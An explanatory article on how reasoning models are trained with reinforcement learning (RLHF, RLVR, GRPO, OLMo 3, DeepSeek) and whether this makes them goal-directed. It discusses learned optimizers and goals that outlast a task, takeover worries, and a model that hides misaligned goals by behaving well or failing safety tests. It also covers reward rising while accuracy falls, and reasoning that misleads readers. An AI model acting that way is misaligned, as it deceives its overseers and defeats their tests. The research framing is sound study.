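# Reasoning models, reinforcement learning and goal-directed behaviour

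## What do "reasoning model" and "goal-directed" mean?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length in writing before it answers or acts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first well-known reasoning model. Developers now run such models as agents, which can use tools (a browser, a command line, a mailbox) over many steps without a person approving each step. AI safety researchers want to know whether the training that made these systems better at solving problems also made them more goal-directed.

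Suppose a user wants last year's total from a spreadsheet that won't open. A chatbot calls its file-reading tool, gets an error, reports it and stops. An agent gets the same error and tries a second program. When that fails, it converts the file to another format, then searches neighbouring folders for a backup, and after an hour it is adding up the original invoices. Most people would call the agent more determined, which is a fair description of its behaviour. But the description leaves open whether the agent internally compares different ways of finding the total, and whether anything in it still favours finding the total once the conversation ends.

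Real systems are harder to classify than this pair. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at the evaluation organisation METR hand-labelled 31 failed runs of an agent built on GPT-4 and 32 failed runs of one built on o1. Over a third of the GPT-4 failures came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of the 32 o1 failures. But half of the o1 failures came from abandoning the task too early, compared with a quarter of the GPT-4 failures. Early stopping still accounted for 15% of the classified failures of GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex tool in *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software jobs. This was the highest share of any configuration.

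The same system can also persist on one task and stall on the next. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had six current systems manage household and work matters over sixty simulated days. In one simulated household, Fable followed up an unanswered request for authorisation and completed a care-allowance task, while Qwen stalled after its requests were rejected. On a childcare funding problem in the same household, Qwen followed up a partial reply until it got a result, while Fable waited for another record before asking.

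### The vocabulary of training

Developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, mostly from the web. The result is a base model. Given a question, a base model continues the text, perhaps with an answer, perhaps with more questions like it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the common name "post-training" for everything developers do to the model after this.

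In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next output. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, write it as π(a | x), the probability of action a given input x. The word doesn't imply strategy or intention, since a policy can pick outputs at random.

An episode is one complete attempt at a task. Suppose the prompt is a competition math problem. The policy writes two thousand words of working, which is its chain of thought, and then the answer 42. A checking program compares 42 with the answer on file and returns 1 if they match or 0 if they do not. That number is the reward, and the episode ends there. An agent's episode might instead contain a hundred commands and their results, followed by a set of software tests.

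In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is an estimate of what people prefer. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the standard pipeline, in which developers fit a reward model to those comparisons and then train the policy to score well with it. The usual fitting rule, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ at σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where r is the reward model's score for an answer to prompt x, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

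Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function that returns a reward only when the answer is verifiably correct. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same title as Lambert's textbook, identifies noisy and inconsistent human judgments as the main difficulty of RLHF. The signal in RLVR is cleaner, but successes may be rare, so the policy has to explore a large space of responses to find any. RLVR also works only where an objective check exists, and even there the check usually measures a narrow part of quality. The review therefore treats the two methods as complements. Developers can apply both to one model, so comparing a released chatbot with a released reasoning model seldom isolates the difference between RLHF and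 RLVR.

### Three properties under one name

"Goal-directed" can describe the behaviour of a system that keeps reaching the same outcome when circumstances change. The essay *Two Tales of AI Takeover* gives the example of a laboratory rat that has learned to take three steps forward and press a lever when a note sounds. Suppose the note sounds when the rat is six steps away. If the rat takes three steps and paws at the air, it has learned a movement. If it walks all six steps and presses the lever, an observer predicts it better by supposing that it is heading for the lever. Psychologists run a related test called reward devaluation. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes it using water in a maze. After the experimenter moves the water, a rat that was acting for the water soon stops running to the old place, while a rat that was acting from habit keeps running there.

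The philosophical source for this behavioural sense is the intentional stance, a method of prediction that the philosopher Dennett (1981) sets out in *True Believers*. The predictor treats the object as a rational agent, works out what beliefs it ought to have in its situation and what desires it ought to have, and expects it to act on those beliefs to further those desires. Dennett contrasts this with predicting from physics and from design, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the set hour without knowing what is inside it. The intentional stance works on people, most mammals and chess computers. For example, someone can use it to predict that a chess computer will not take a knight if doing so loses a rook. In his view, a system that this method predicts reliably and in volume has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense, with no further condition to meet.

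Something qualifies only if treating it as having desires helps predict its behaviour. Dennett gives the example of the lectern in his lecture room, which one could say wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world. Everybody already knew the lectern would stay put, so the talk of desire adds no predictive power. Dennett insists that, although adopting the stance is a choice, whether it adds predictive power in a given case is an objective matter.

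Internal optimization is a different property, defined by how a system works rather than by how well its behaviour can be predicted. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training a neural network is also a search, over the network's parameters, and the paper calls the training algorithm the base optimizer. If the trained network itself runs a search, it is a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer, and the objective it uses is its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is not guaranteed to match the reward. In a 2021 interview on the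 podcast AXRP, Hubinger called this definition "very mechanistic" and named Dennett's stance as one of the alternatives.

People who worry about AI systems taking control usually mean something stronger, that the system has goals of its own that last beyond the task. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* calls these "context-independent, beyond-episode outcome-preferences" that a model forms in training. A beyond-episode preference concerns the world after the current attempt is over, and a context-independent one does not depend on the prompt. The agent with the spreadsheet may be working for an hour only because a user asked for a total, and it would have done different work if asked for something else. An agent with a goal of its own would have the same goal in both conversations. The essay accepts that developers are training systems to be coherent and flexible in the rat's sense, but doubts that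 this leads to lasting preferences of this kind.

### Having one property without the others

A thermostat has the behavioural property to a small degree. If someone opens a window in January, the boiler runs longer and the room stays near the set temperature. The thermostat does this with a switch that closes when the temperature falls below a threshold set by the householder, and it does not compare alternatives.

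One might reply that a thermostat is too trivial to count as goal-directed. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition" along those lines: an animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and no single physical mechanism covers exactly those cases, so describing it as wanting food captures something that a description of the mechanisms would miss. A thermostat fails this condition because one switch explains everything it does.

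The condition is sensible, but a large enough store of routines could meet it without any search. Hubinger and colleagues point out that simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe. They also compare a memorised list of turns, which solves one maze, with a general path-finding algorithm, which solves all of them. The two behave identically in the training maze, so an observer could not tell them apart there. The spreadsheet agent could be either sort of system. If its training contained thousands of episodes in which a second program worked after the first had failed, a habit of trying the next tool on the list would produce much of that hour of work.

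A system can search without having lasting goals. A traditional chess program, for example, searches and scores positions but has no preference about anything after checkmate. A system with lasting goals of its own might also not show them in its behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that a system with misaligned internal goals could behave well, or fail a safety test, when doing so served those goals.

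Direct evidence that a model encodes a goal does not necessarily show that it pursues the goal robustly or uses search. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a coding model from the Qwen family as it wrote programs for lists of small jobs. They found an encoding of the next job in 122 of its attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. A probe's description of a job was already correct about 90% of the time three tokens (short pieces of text) before the code for that job began, and the encoding lasted while the model wrote the code. But the researchers distinguish persistence over time from persistence against obstacles, which they report models of this size do not robustly show. Encoding the next job is also different from search, which would involve comparing possible jobs.

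Dennett gives a reason not to make these separations absolute. He imagines upgrading the thermostat with an eye that recognises shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to shop around for fuel. Each addition requires more complicated inner states, until only one interpretation of those states fits how the device interacts with the world. Varied, competent behaviour is therefore some evidence about what is inside a system. It is much weaker evidence that the system performs a search internally, since a very large collection of learned heuristics is also complicated. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

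### Ability and effort

A more capable model reaches more goals even if it is no more persistent. Suppose two models attempt tasks of twenty steps and neither ever retries a step. One gets each step right 90% of the time, the other 99%. The weaker model will finish about 12% of its tasks and the stronger about 82%. Measuring goal-directedness by finished tasks would therefore show a large difference between two equally persistent systems. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a model that never reaches the goal may be goal-directed but lack the necessary skill.

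The number of times a model retries also depends on what it knows how to do. If it knows only one way to open a file and that fails, it can only repeat the attempt or give up. o1 may repeat failed actions less than GPT-4 partly because it knows more alternatives. Its tendency to give up early is just as ambiguous, since the METR researchers suggest that o1 may have failed on harder tasks, where any system has more reason to stop.

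Everitt and colleagues try to measure goal-directedness separately from ability. They define it as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities towards a given goal, and they compare a model's score with the score it would have got by using its abilities in full. In one of their tasks, a model has to build a tower from blocks whose heights it can measure only roughly. A model that is bad at measuring can still count as fully goal-directed if it does its best. A model is less than fully goal-directed if it measures carefully when that is the whole task but carelessly when it is one step of a larger task.

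Another partial remedy is to compare systems only on cases where they knew the same things. Zhang and colleagues picked out 275 cases in which OpenAI's Astra and DeepSeek had both recognised the problem in time and on good evidence. Astra resolved 262 of them and DeepSeek 207, so the gap does not come only from how well each system notices problems. It could still come from skill in carrying out the remaining steps, or from the software around the model, because Astra ran in a different set-up from the other systems. For a study of training, the cleanest comparison would be between copies of one model saved before and after reinforcement learning, with some allowance for the ability it gained in between.

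An instrumental goal is something that a system pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Access to a file can be an instrumental goal. So can money, computing power or not being switched off, each of which would help with many different goals. Arghal and colleagues tested a simple case with GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, in a grid where a locked door blocked the way to the target. The model fetched the key and reached the target every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which no longer had a use. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves off the best route were towards the key. Fetching the key in the first grid looks like pursuing an instrumental goal, but the second grid suggests that the model has some tendency to go for keys even when they are useless, which the first grid alone could not show.

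Does training language models to solve problems by reinforcement learning make them more goal-directed than their greater ability alone would explain? If so, does the training only make their behaviour more persistent, or does it also produce optimization inside the model and goals that outlast the task?

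## How are reasoning models trained?

OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained o1. It said in 2024 that the model's results improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason, but it did not publish the training tasks or the algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights, and described how it was trained. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, rewarding it for correct answers and for following a set format. R1-Zero learned to write long reasoning without worked examples to imitate. But that reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek added a supervised training stage before reinforcement learning when it trained R1.

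Many later pipelines contain more stages. The best-documented case is OLMo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage, and the institute published the data, code, intermediate checkpoints and finished models. The larger reasoning version has 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, so its figures are a better guide to how the stages fit together than to what the biggest developers spend.

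### From web text to worked reasoning

The researchers first trained the 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. They then trained it on a smaller collection chosen to improve mathematics, programming and question answering, a stage called midtraining. A third stage, on long documents, increased the amount of text the model could handle at once to about 65,000 tokens. These three stages produced the base model.

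The midtraining data included instructions and reasoning traces to prepare the model for later training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's current main series, similarly describes adding data from agent tasks during midtraining. A recent base model has therefore been trained on many worked solutions, and perhaps many records of agents completing tasks, before anyone rewards it for solving problems. Researchers who use a base model as the baseline for measuring the effects of reinforcement learning need to allow for this.

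In supervised training, the developer trains the base model to reproduce example responses token by token. OLMo 3's supervised set has about 2.25 million examples, most with a long reasoning trace before the answer. Other reasoning models generated these traces. QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, generated most of the traces for mathematics and code, and DeepSeek-R1 generated the ones for chat and safety. For one large group of programming problems, the researchers generated up to 16 solutions per problem and used test cases to filter out the wrong ones. They also removed traces that were incomplete or very repetitive.

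At this point OLMo 3 has received no reward, but it has learned to imitate models that have. If reinforcement learning taught QwQ or R1 to try again after a failure, OLMo 3 could have learned to do the same by imitating them. Comparing OLMo 3 just before and just after its own reinforcement learning could therefore understate the total effect of reinforcement learning.

Preference training comes next. OLMo 3 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers, as RLHF does, but without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry rule for the probability that answer y₁ beats answer y₂, but replaces the reward model's score with β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), where π is the model being trained, π_ref is the model before this stage, and β is a constant. Training makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to π_ref, and the other answer less likely.

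Ettinger and colleagues built the answer pairs for OLMo 3's reasoning training without having people compare the answers. For each of 200,000 prompts, they took the preferred answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, assuming that the larger model would usually do better. They tested this method on a 7-billion-parameter development version. Further supervised training on the preferred answers alone lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while training on the pairs raised it to 72.9. They suspect that the preferred answers were weaker than examples the model had already learned from, but that the contrast with much worse answers was still informative.

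### Turning scores into updates

The last stage of OLMo 3's training is RLVR, using a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward for each attempt, and compares the actual reward with the prediction. GRPO drops the critic, which reduces the compute needed for training, and instead compares each attempt's reward with the rewards for other attempts at the same prompt.

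The policy writes a group of G answers to one prompt, and the grader gives each a reward r. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage means that the answer did better than the policy's average on this prompt. The training procedure then raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in answers with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage.

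Suppose the policy writes 8 answers to a competition problem and 2 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The two correct answers together have the same total weight in the update as the six wrong ones.

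Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so every step of a correct answer is reinforced, whether or not it helped. One of the correct answers might use 3,000 tokens on a substitution that leads nowhere before solving the problem another way, and those tokens still get +1.73. A wrong answer might contain a flawless derivation with a mistake only in the last line, and all of its tokens get −0.58.

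Some of this evens out over many samples. If the useless substitution appears in one of the two correct answers and in three of the six wrong ones, the pushes on it add up to 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about zero. If it appears in both correct answers and three wrong ones, the total is about +1.73, and the model becomes more likely to try it. GRPO therefore strengthens whatever tends to accompany success, which can include habits that contribute nothing as well as useful steps.

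If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Ettinger and colleagues discarded such groups and drew new prompts until the batch was full. Before training the smaller OLMo 3 model, they also removed any problem that the starting checkpoint solved in more than 62.5% of attempts. The model therefore learns mostly from problems it can solve sometimes but not reliably.

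OLMo 3 leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the example would be +0.75 and −0.25. The division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems. It multiplies the advantages by 2 when half the answers are correct, but by about 3 when only one in eight is. OLMo 3 also averages over all the tokens in the batch, whereas the original method averages over the tokens of each answer separately. Under the original method, a wrong answer of 20,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens gets. Some of the growth in reasoning length in models trained with the original formula may therefore be a side effect of the averaging, which would make it weak evidence that those models had learned to work harder.

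### Outcome and process rewards

An outcome reward depends only on how an episode ends, while a process reward scores the steps along the way. OLMo 3 uses outcome rewards. For mathematics, a program converts the final answer to a standard form and compares it with the correct answer using symbolic algebra software. For code, another program runs the response against test cases. The researchers tried both giving partial credit for the share of tests passed and giving a reward of 1 only when every test passed. For instruction following, where each prompt has up to five constraints, a set of functions checks each constraint, and the response gets a reward of 1 only if it meets them all.

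Chat prompts have no such check, so a version of Qwen3 32B scores each response between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer. Of the 104,869 prompts in the set, about 30,000 are mathematics, another 30,000 instruction following, 23,000 code and 21,000 chat. Another language model therefore grades about a fifth of the prompts in a stage usually called "verifiable rewards".

For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek has the policy itself grade attempts against written rubrics, and it no longer trains a separate RLHF-style reward model for its V4 series. It uses reinforcement learning to improve the policy's grading and its answers at the same time. DeepSeek reports that this makes the scoring highly robust and needs only a minimal set of diverse human annotations.

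The reasoning text usually receives no score of its own. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not have access to it. Training still changes the reasoning, because chain-of-thought tokens get the same advantage as answer tokens. Reinforcement learning makes reasoning more likely if it tends to come before high-scoring results, and a grader that scores only the result cannot penalize muddled or misleading reasoning.

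Length is a common exception. DeepSeek trains its specialist models for three levels of effort, each with its own length penalty and limit on total text. At the highest level, it also instructs the model to be as thorough as possible and to test its logic against every edge case. The developer's choice of setting therefore partly determines how long one of these models keeps working on a problem, so a test of persistence should state which setting it used.

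Developers can also make the feedback more detailed without scoring the reasoning itself. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares outcome-only GRPO with GiGPO, which uses the same outcome rewards but works out which parts of an episode deserve credit, and with PPO, whose critic gives feedback during the episode. With all three methods, the trained agents solved more tasks than their base models even when both had many attempts. This bears on the dispute over whether the training creates abilities or brings out existing ones.

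A reward is only as reliable as the check used to compute it. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training on one or a few GPUs, mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### What limits the change

Each update could in principle change the policy a great deal, since a few lucky answers might dominate a batch. GRPO limits this by clipping, which it takes from PPO. For each token, the procedure computes the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy before the update. It then uses

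min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) A)

where the clip function holds ρ between the two limits. Suppose both limits are 20%. If a token in a correct answer had a probability of 10%, the update gains from raising it to 12%, but gains nothing more from raising it further.

Clipping limits how much a token's probability can change in one update, but changes can compound over many updates. Each update starts from the new probability, so ten updates in a row at the 20% limit could raise the token's probability from 10% to 62%. OLMo 3 sets the upper limit slightly higher than the lower one, which leaves more room for increases.

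A KL penalty restricts the distance. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. With the penalty, the training procedure maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is a fixed earlier copy of the model, usually the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Consider a choice between two tokens. Moving the first from a probability of 50% to 90% gives a divergence of 0.37. Moving it from 1% to 90% gives 3.82, about ten times as much. A behaviour that the earlier model almost never showed is therefore expensive to make common, and the extra reward has to be worth the price.

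Ettinger and colleagues removed this penalty, as they say many others now do, because it restricted updates and training stayed stable without it. They also saw no over-optimization. This is reassuring about benchmark scores, but without the penalty, nothing in OLMo 3's formula keeps the final policy close to its starting point.

Training on a mix of tasks can also keep a model from improving on one measure at the expense of another. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a model on instruction following alone, its chat quality fell as its instruction-following score rose. In the full mixture, the judge's scores on chat prompts kept the responses well formed while instruction following still improved. The mixed run earned lower rewards in every domain than single-domain runs did, but it performed as well or better on separate benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that mixing may make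 the model less prone to over-fitting its training reward.

### Long tasks with tools

OLMo 3's reasoning model mostly practises on prompts that it answers in a single response. Developers of larger models add training in which the model takes actions over several steps. The developer gives the model a task and a sandbox, an isolated computer where mistakes do no harm. The model writes some reasoning and then a command. The sandbox runs the command and returns the output, which becomes part of the text the model reads before its next step. This repeats until the model declares the task finished or reaches a limit, and then a grader checks the result.

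The mathematics can stay the same when a model is trained to act as an agent. If the agent runs a hundred commands in one attempt, outcome-only GRPO gives them all the same advantage, as it does with the tokens of a mathematical answer. If the agent deletes the wrong file, restores it from a backup and then passes the tests, the update reinforces both the deletion and the recovery. Developers normally exclude the sandbox's output from the update, since the policy did not generate it.

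The reports on Moonshot AI's Kimi models illustrate how this stage has grown. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a large pipeline for generating agent data and a joint reinforcement-learning stage in which the model interacted with real and synthetic environments. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) adds reinforcement learning on text and images together, and a system that divides a complex task among agents working in parallel. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of effort. The training infrastructure preserves the state of an attempt and its sandbox, and supports episodes of up to a million tokens.

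Much of the work now goes into making tasks. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek used established algorithms and put almost all its effort into training material. Automated pipelines generated checkable tasks with reference solutions and reward signals, and built interactive environments where an agent could attempt tasks efficiently. DeepSeek then removed duplicates and adjusted the difficulty. It attributes essentially all of the model's gains to the scale, variety and checkability of this material. This is a developer's judgment of its own product, but it fits how GRPO works. A policy can learn only from tasks that it sometimes but not always solves, so a stronger policy needs a fresh supply of harder ones.

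DeepSeek's previous series, V3.2, discarded its reasoning whenever the user sent a new message, and had to work out again where it stood in the task. In tasks with tools, V4 keeps its entire reasoning history, including across user messages, so it can still read a plan from near the start of a long task hundreds of steps later. V4 may therefore seem to pursue an aim more steadily simply because the aim is still in its context.

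DeepSeek-V4 also shows that a released reasoning model may not get its final form from reward at all. The company first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, each with supervised examples followed by GRPO. Earlier versions then went through a mixed reinforcement-learning stage. For V4, DeepSeek replaced that stage with on-policy distillation, in which one student model learns from more than ten of these specialists. The student writes its own attempts, and the training procedure moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of the relevant specialist. It minimizes

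L = Σ w_i KL(π ‖ π_i)

where π is the student, π_i is specialist i and w_i is that specialist's weight.

This differs from ordinary supervised training because the student trains on text it generated, including its own mistakes. It also differs from RLVR because the training signal comes from a specialist's probabilities for each token rather than from the outcome of the episode. Outcome rewards shaped the specialists, and the student inherits whatever effects carry over through their token probabilities. Verma cites the Qwen team as reaching a frontier mathematics score this way with about a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning needed. Arguments about what outcome rewards do to a model therefore apply directly to DeepSeek's specialists, but only indirectly to the model that people use.

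### Episode length and computing power

OLMo 3's answers during training could be up to about 32,000 tokens long and averaged more than 10,000. In one measurement, the mean was 14,628 tokens per answer, or very roughly 11,000 English words. Kimi K3's infrastructure supports episodes of a million tokens, about thirty times OLMo 3's maximum.

Generating answers takes most of the training time. In one typical OLMo 3 run, each training step took about 1,000 seconds, of which updating the model took 125. Ettinger and colleagues used about five times as much computing power to generate answers as to learn from them for the 32-billion-parameter model, and about fourteen times as much for the smaller model. To avoid waiting for answers to finish, they load new weights into the system while it is still generating, so successive versions of the model may write different parts of one long answer.

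The reported hardware and running times are enough to estimate roughly what share of the total compute went to reinforcement learning. A GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day.

| Stage of the 32-billion-parameter model | Hardware and time | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 512 GPUs for 9.5 days, then 1,024 for 35 days | 40,700 |
| Midtraining and long documents | 1,024 GPUs for about 2.5 days | 2,600 |
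| Supervised training | 1,024 GPUs for 1.5 days | 1,500 |
| Reinforcement learning, first release | 224 GPUs for about 5 days | 1,100 |
| Reinforcement learning, continued for OLMo 3.1 | 224 GPUs for 21 days | 4,700 |

Reinforcement learning took about 2% of the computing power for the first release and about 12% after the extension. These shares leave out the small preference stage, the evaluations after supervised training, and experiments on smaller models. Performance was still rising when the researchers ran out of computing power and stopped the extension.

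The scores after each stage show what this bought.

| Test | After supervised training | After preference training | After 750 steps of reinforcement learning | After 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

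The model had most of its skill at mathematics and programming before reinforcement learning began, as expected of a model that had already imitated stronger reasoners. The largest gain was in following precise instructions, where the score doubled. Part of that gain probably came from practice, since the training prompts drew on a companion set of constraints made for the same benchmark. Chat quality fell back to the level it had reached after supervised training.

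OLMo 3's 12% may be a poor guide to the strongest systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish comparable accounts of their leading models, so outsiders do not know how many tasks and environments these companies use, how long the episodes are, how they combine different graders, whether they apply a KL penalty, or how they divide computing power between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The companies also do not release checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Developers who publish their final weights sometimes withhold the earlier ones too. Ettinger and colleagues note, for example, that Qwen 3 32B has no released base model. Outside researchers can therefore directly compare OLMo 3 and other smaller open models before and after reinforcement learning, but they can compare only the finished versions of the most capable systems.

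## Why might rewarding solved problems make a model more goal-directed?

GRPO reinforces whatever tends to accompany success. If attempts in which the model pursues the goal harder succeed more often, training should make such attempts more common, and the model should become more goal-directed in the behavioural sense. This selection argument is probably right, but how widely it applies depends on what the training tasks reward and on whether a habit learned on one task carries over to others.

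### Imitation and reward

Suppose that 30% of the people who write about a hard problem online try one approach, see it fail and say they are stuck. A model trained to predict their text will learn to give up about 30% of the time too, because its error is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If a developer then rewards the model only for correct answers, giving up never gets a reward, so training pushes its probability towards zero as long as some other continuation sometimes succeeds. The reward also changes which methods the model uses. Few people would write out a search through 10,000 cases, so a model trained only to predict human text would rarely produce one, but a search that finds the right answer is rewarded as much as an elegant proof.

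The essay *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, written about three months after OpenAI announced o1, uses this difference to argue that developers should stay with "pure language modeling". This includes models trained to predict text and then given some RLHF, as long as the RLHF doesn't make them much more capable. The author argues that such models are relatively safe because they mimic text produced by human-level intelligence and so have little pressure to surpass it. At each step of their reasoning, they only choose a good next token, in language that people can read. The author also argues that they have no reason to become agentic or lie strategically, because nobody has trained them to plan ahead.

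The author worries about "open-ended RL", which rewards models for solving complex problems in order to make them more capable. In ordinary language modelling, training scores the first token on how well it predicts the next piece of text. In reinforcement learning, the reward for the whole sequence also counts towards the first token, so training reinforces an odd opening if it sets up a good solution. The author concludes that open-ended RL rewards strategic and agentic behaviour. It also removes human ability as a natural stopping point and rewards reasoning that helps the model reach the answer, even if that reasoning misleads a reader.

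A commenter asked why RLHF would not have the same effect, since it also rewards whole responses. The author replied that planning ahead helps with complex problems but is much less useful for producing text that a user will like. The difference is therefore in the tasks, since both methods give credit to early tokens. This seems right, but it makes the danger depend on what developers train the model to do. The contrast with pure language modelling is also less clear than it was, because recent base models have already learned from worked solutions and records of agents at work, and predicting a stubborn programmer's messages requires predicting stubbornness.

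Like the author, the same commenter expected reinforcement learning to make models more agentic, but he thought the trade worthwhile because it could make their reasoning easier to oversee. He imagined a large model that learns to answer modular arithmetic problems directly, and a small one that can solve them only after reinforcement learning teaches it to write out the steps. The small model therefore probably relies on its written steps, which an overseer can read. The author objected to comparing systems at equal capability, because the first priority should be to keep capability below a dangerous level.

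Reinforcement learning can also spread traits that developers want. OpenAI researchers trained a model on realistic scenarios that rewarded good conduct, and it improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. The case against open-ended reinforcement learning therefore depends on what rewarding solved problems encourages.

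### Selection, round by round

Suppose that 10% of a model's attempts are persistent, meaning that the model tries another approach when the first one fails. Persistent attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 40%. In each round, the developer keeps only the successful attempts and trains the model to match their mix of persistent and other attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, 60 of the 100 persistent ones succeed, as do 360 of the other 900. Persistent attempts therefore make up 60 of the 420 successes, or about 14%, and this becomes their share of the model's attempts in the next round.

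The odds of persistence grow by a factor of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 in every round. The share of persistent attempts rises from 10% to 14%, 20%, 27%, 36%, 46% and, in the sixth round, 56%. The developer never rewarded persistence itself. If persistent attempts succeeded as often as the others, the share would stay at 10%.

Evolutionary biologists use the Price equation to calculate how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for the reinforcement learning of language models. When each attempt passes on its traits unchanged, the standard equation reduces to

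Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is 1 for an attempt with the trait and 0 for one without it, w is the attempt's weight in the next round, and a bar marks an average. In the example, w is the chance of success. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018 and the average success rate is 0.42, so persistence rises by 0.043, from 10% to 14.3%. Soubki and colleagues tested their version on language models trained with GRPO, and its estimates closely tracked the changes they measured in the models' sampled outputs.

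Soubki and colleagues are mainly interested in traits that nobody meant to reward. Suppose that the phrase "let me be thorough" appears in half of the persistent attempts and a tenth of the others, and has no effect on success. At first, it appears in 14% of all attempts. As persistent attempts replace the others, that share approaches 50%. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking.

Training might also make a model more persistent even if persistence doesn't help it solve problems. A model might tend to keep going when it has already had a good idea, and the idea might be what produces the success. Rewarding the success would then reinforce the persistence as well. A rise in persistence during training is therefore weak evidence that the tasks required it.

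In December 2026, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a framework for measuring the training pressures that change how common a trait is. The researchers report that they verified it empirically across reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. They hope it will replace arguments that are still mostly qualitative, and let developers find and remove the pressure that makes a misaligned trait more common. Measuring these pressures requires recognising the trait, which is fairly easy for retrying a failed command and much harder for having a goal that outlasts the task.

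A simple count can even give the wrong direction for the pressure. Suppose a model attempts an easy problem and a hard one the same number of times.

| Problem | Share of attempts that are persistent | Success of persistent attempts | Success of other attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| Hard | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Both together | 30% | 40% | 55% |

Persistence looks harmful when the two problems' results are combined only because the model persists mostly on the hard problem. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so it would reinforce persistence on both problems.

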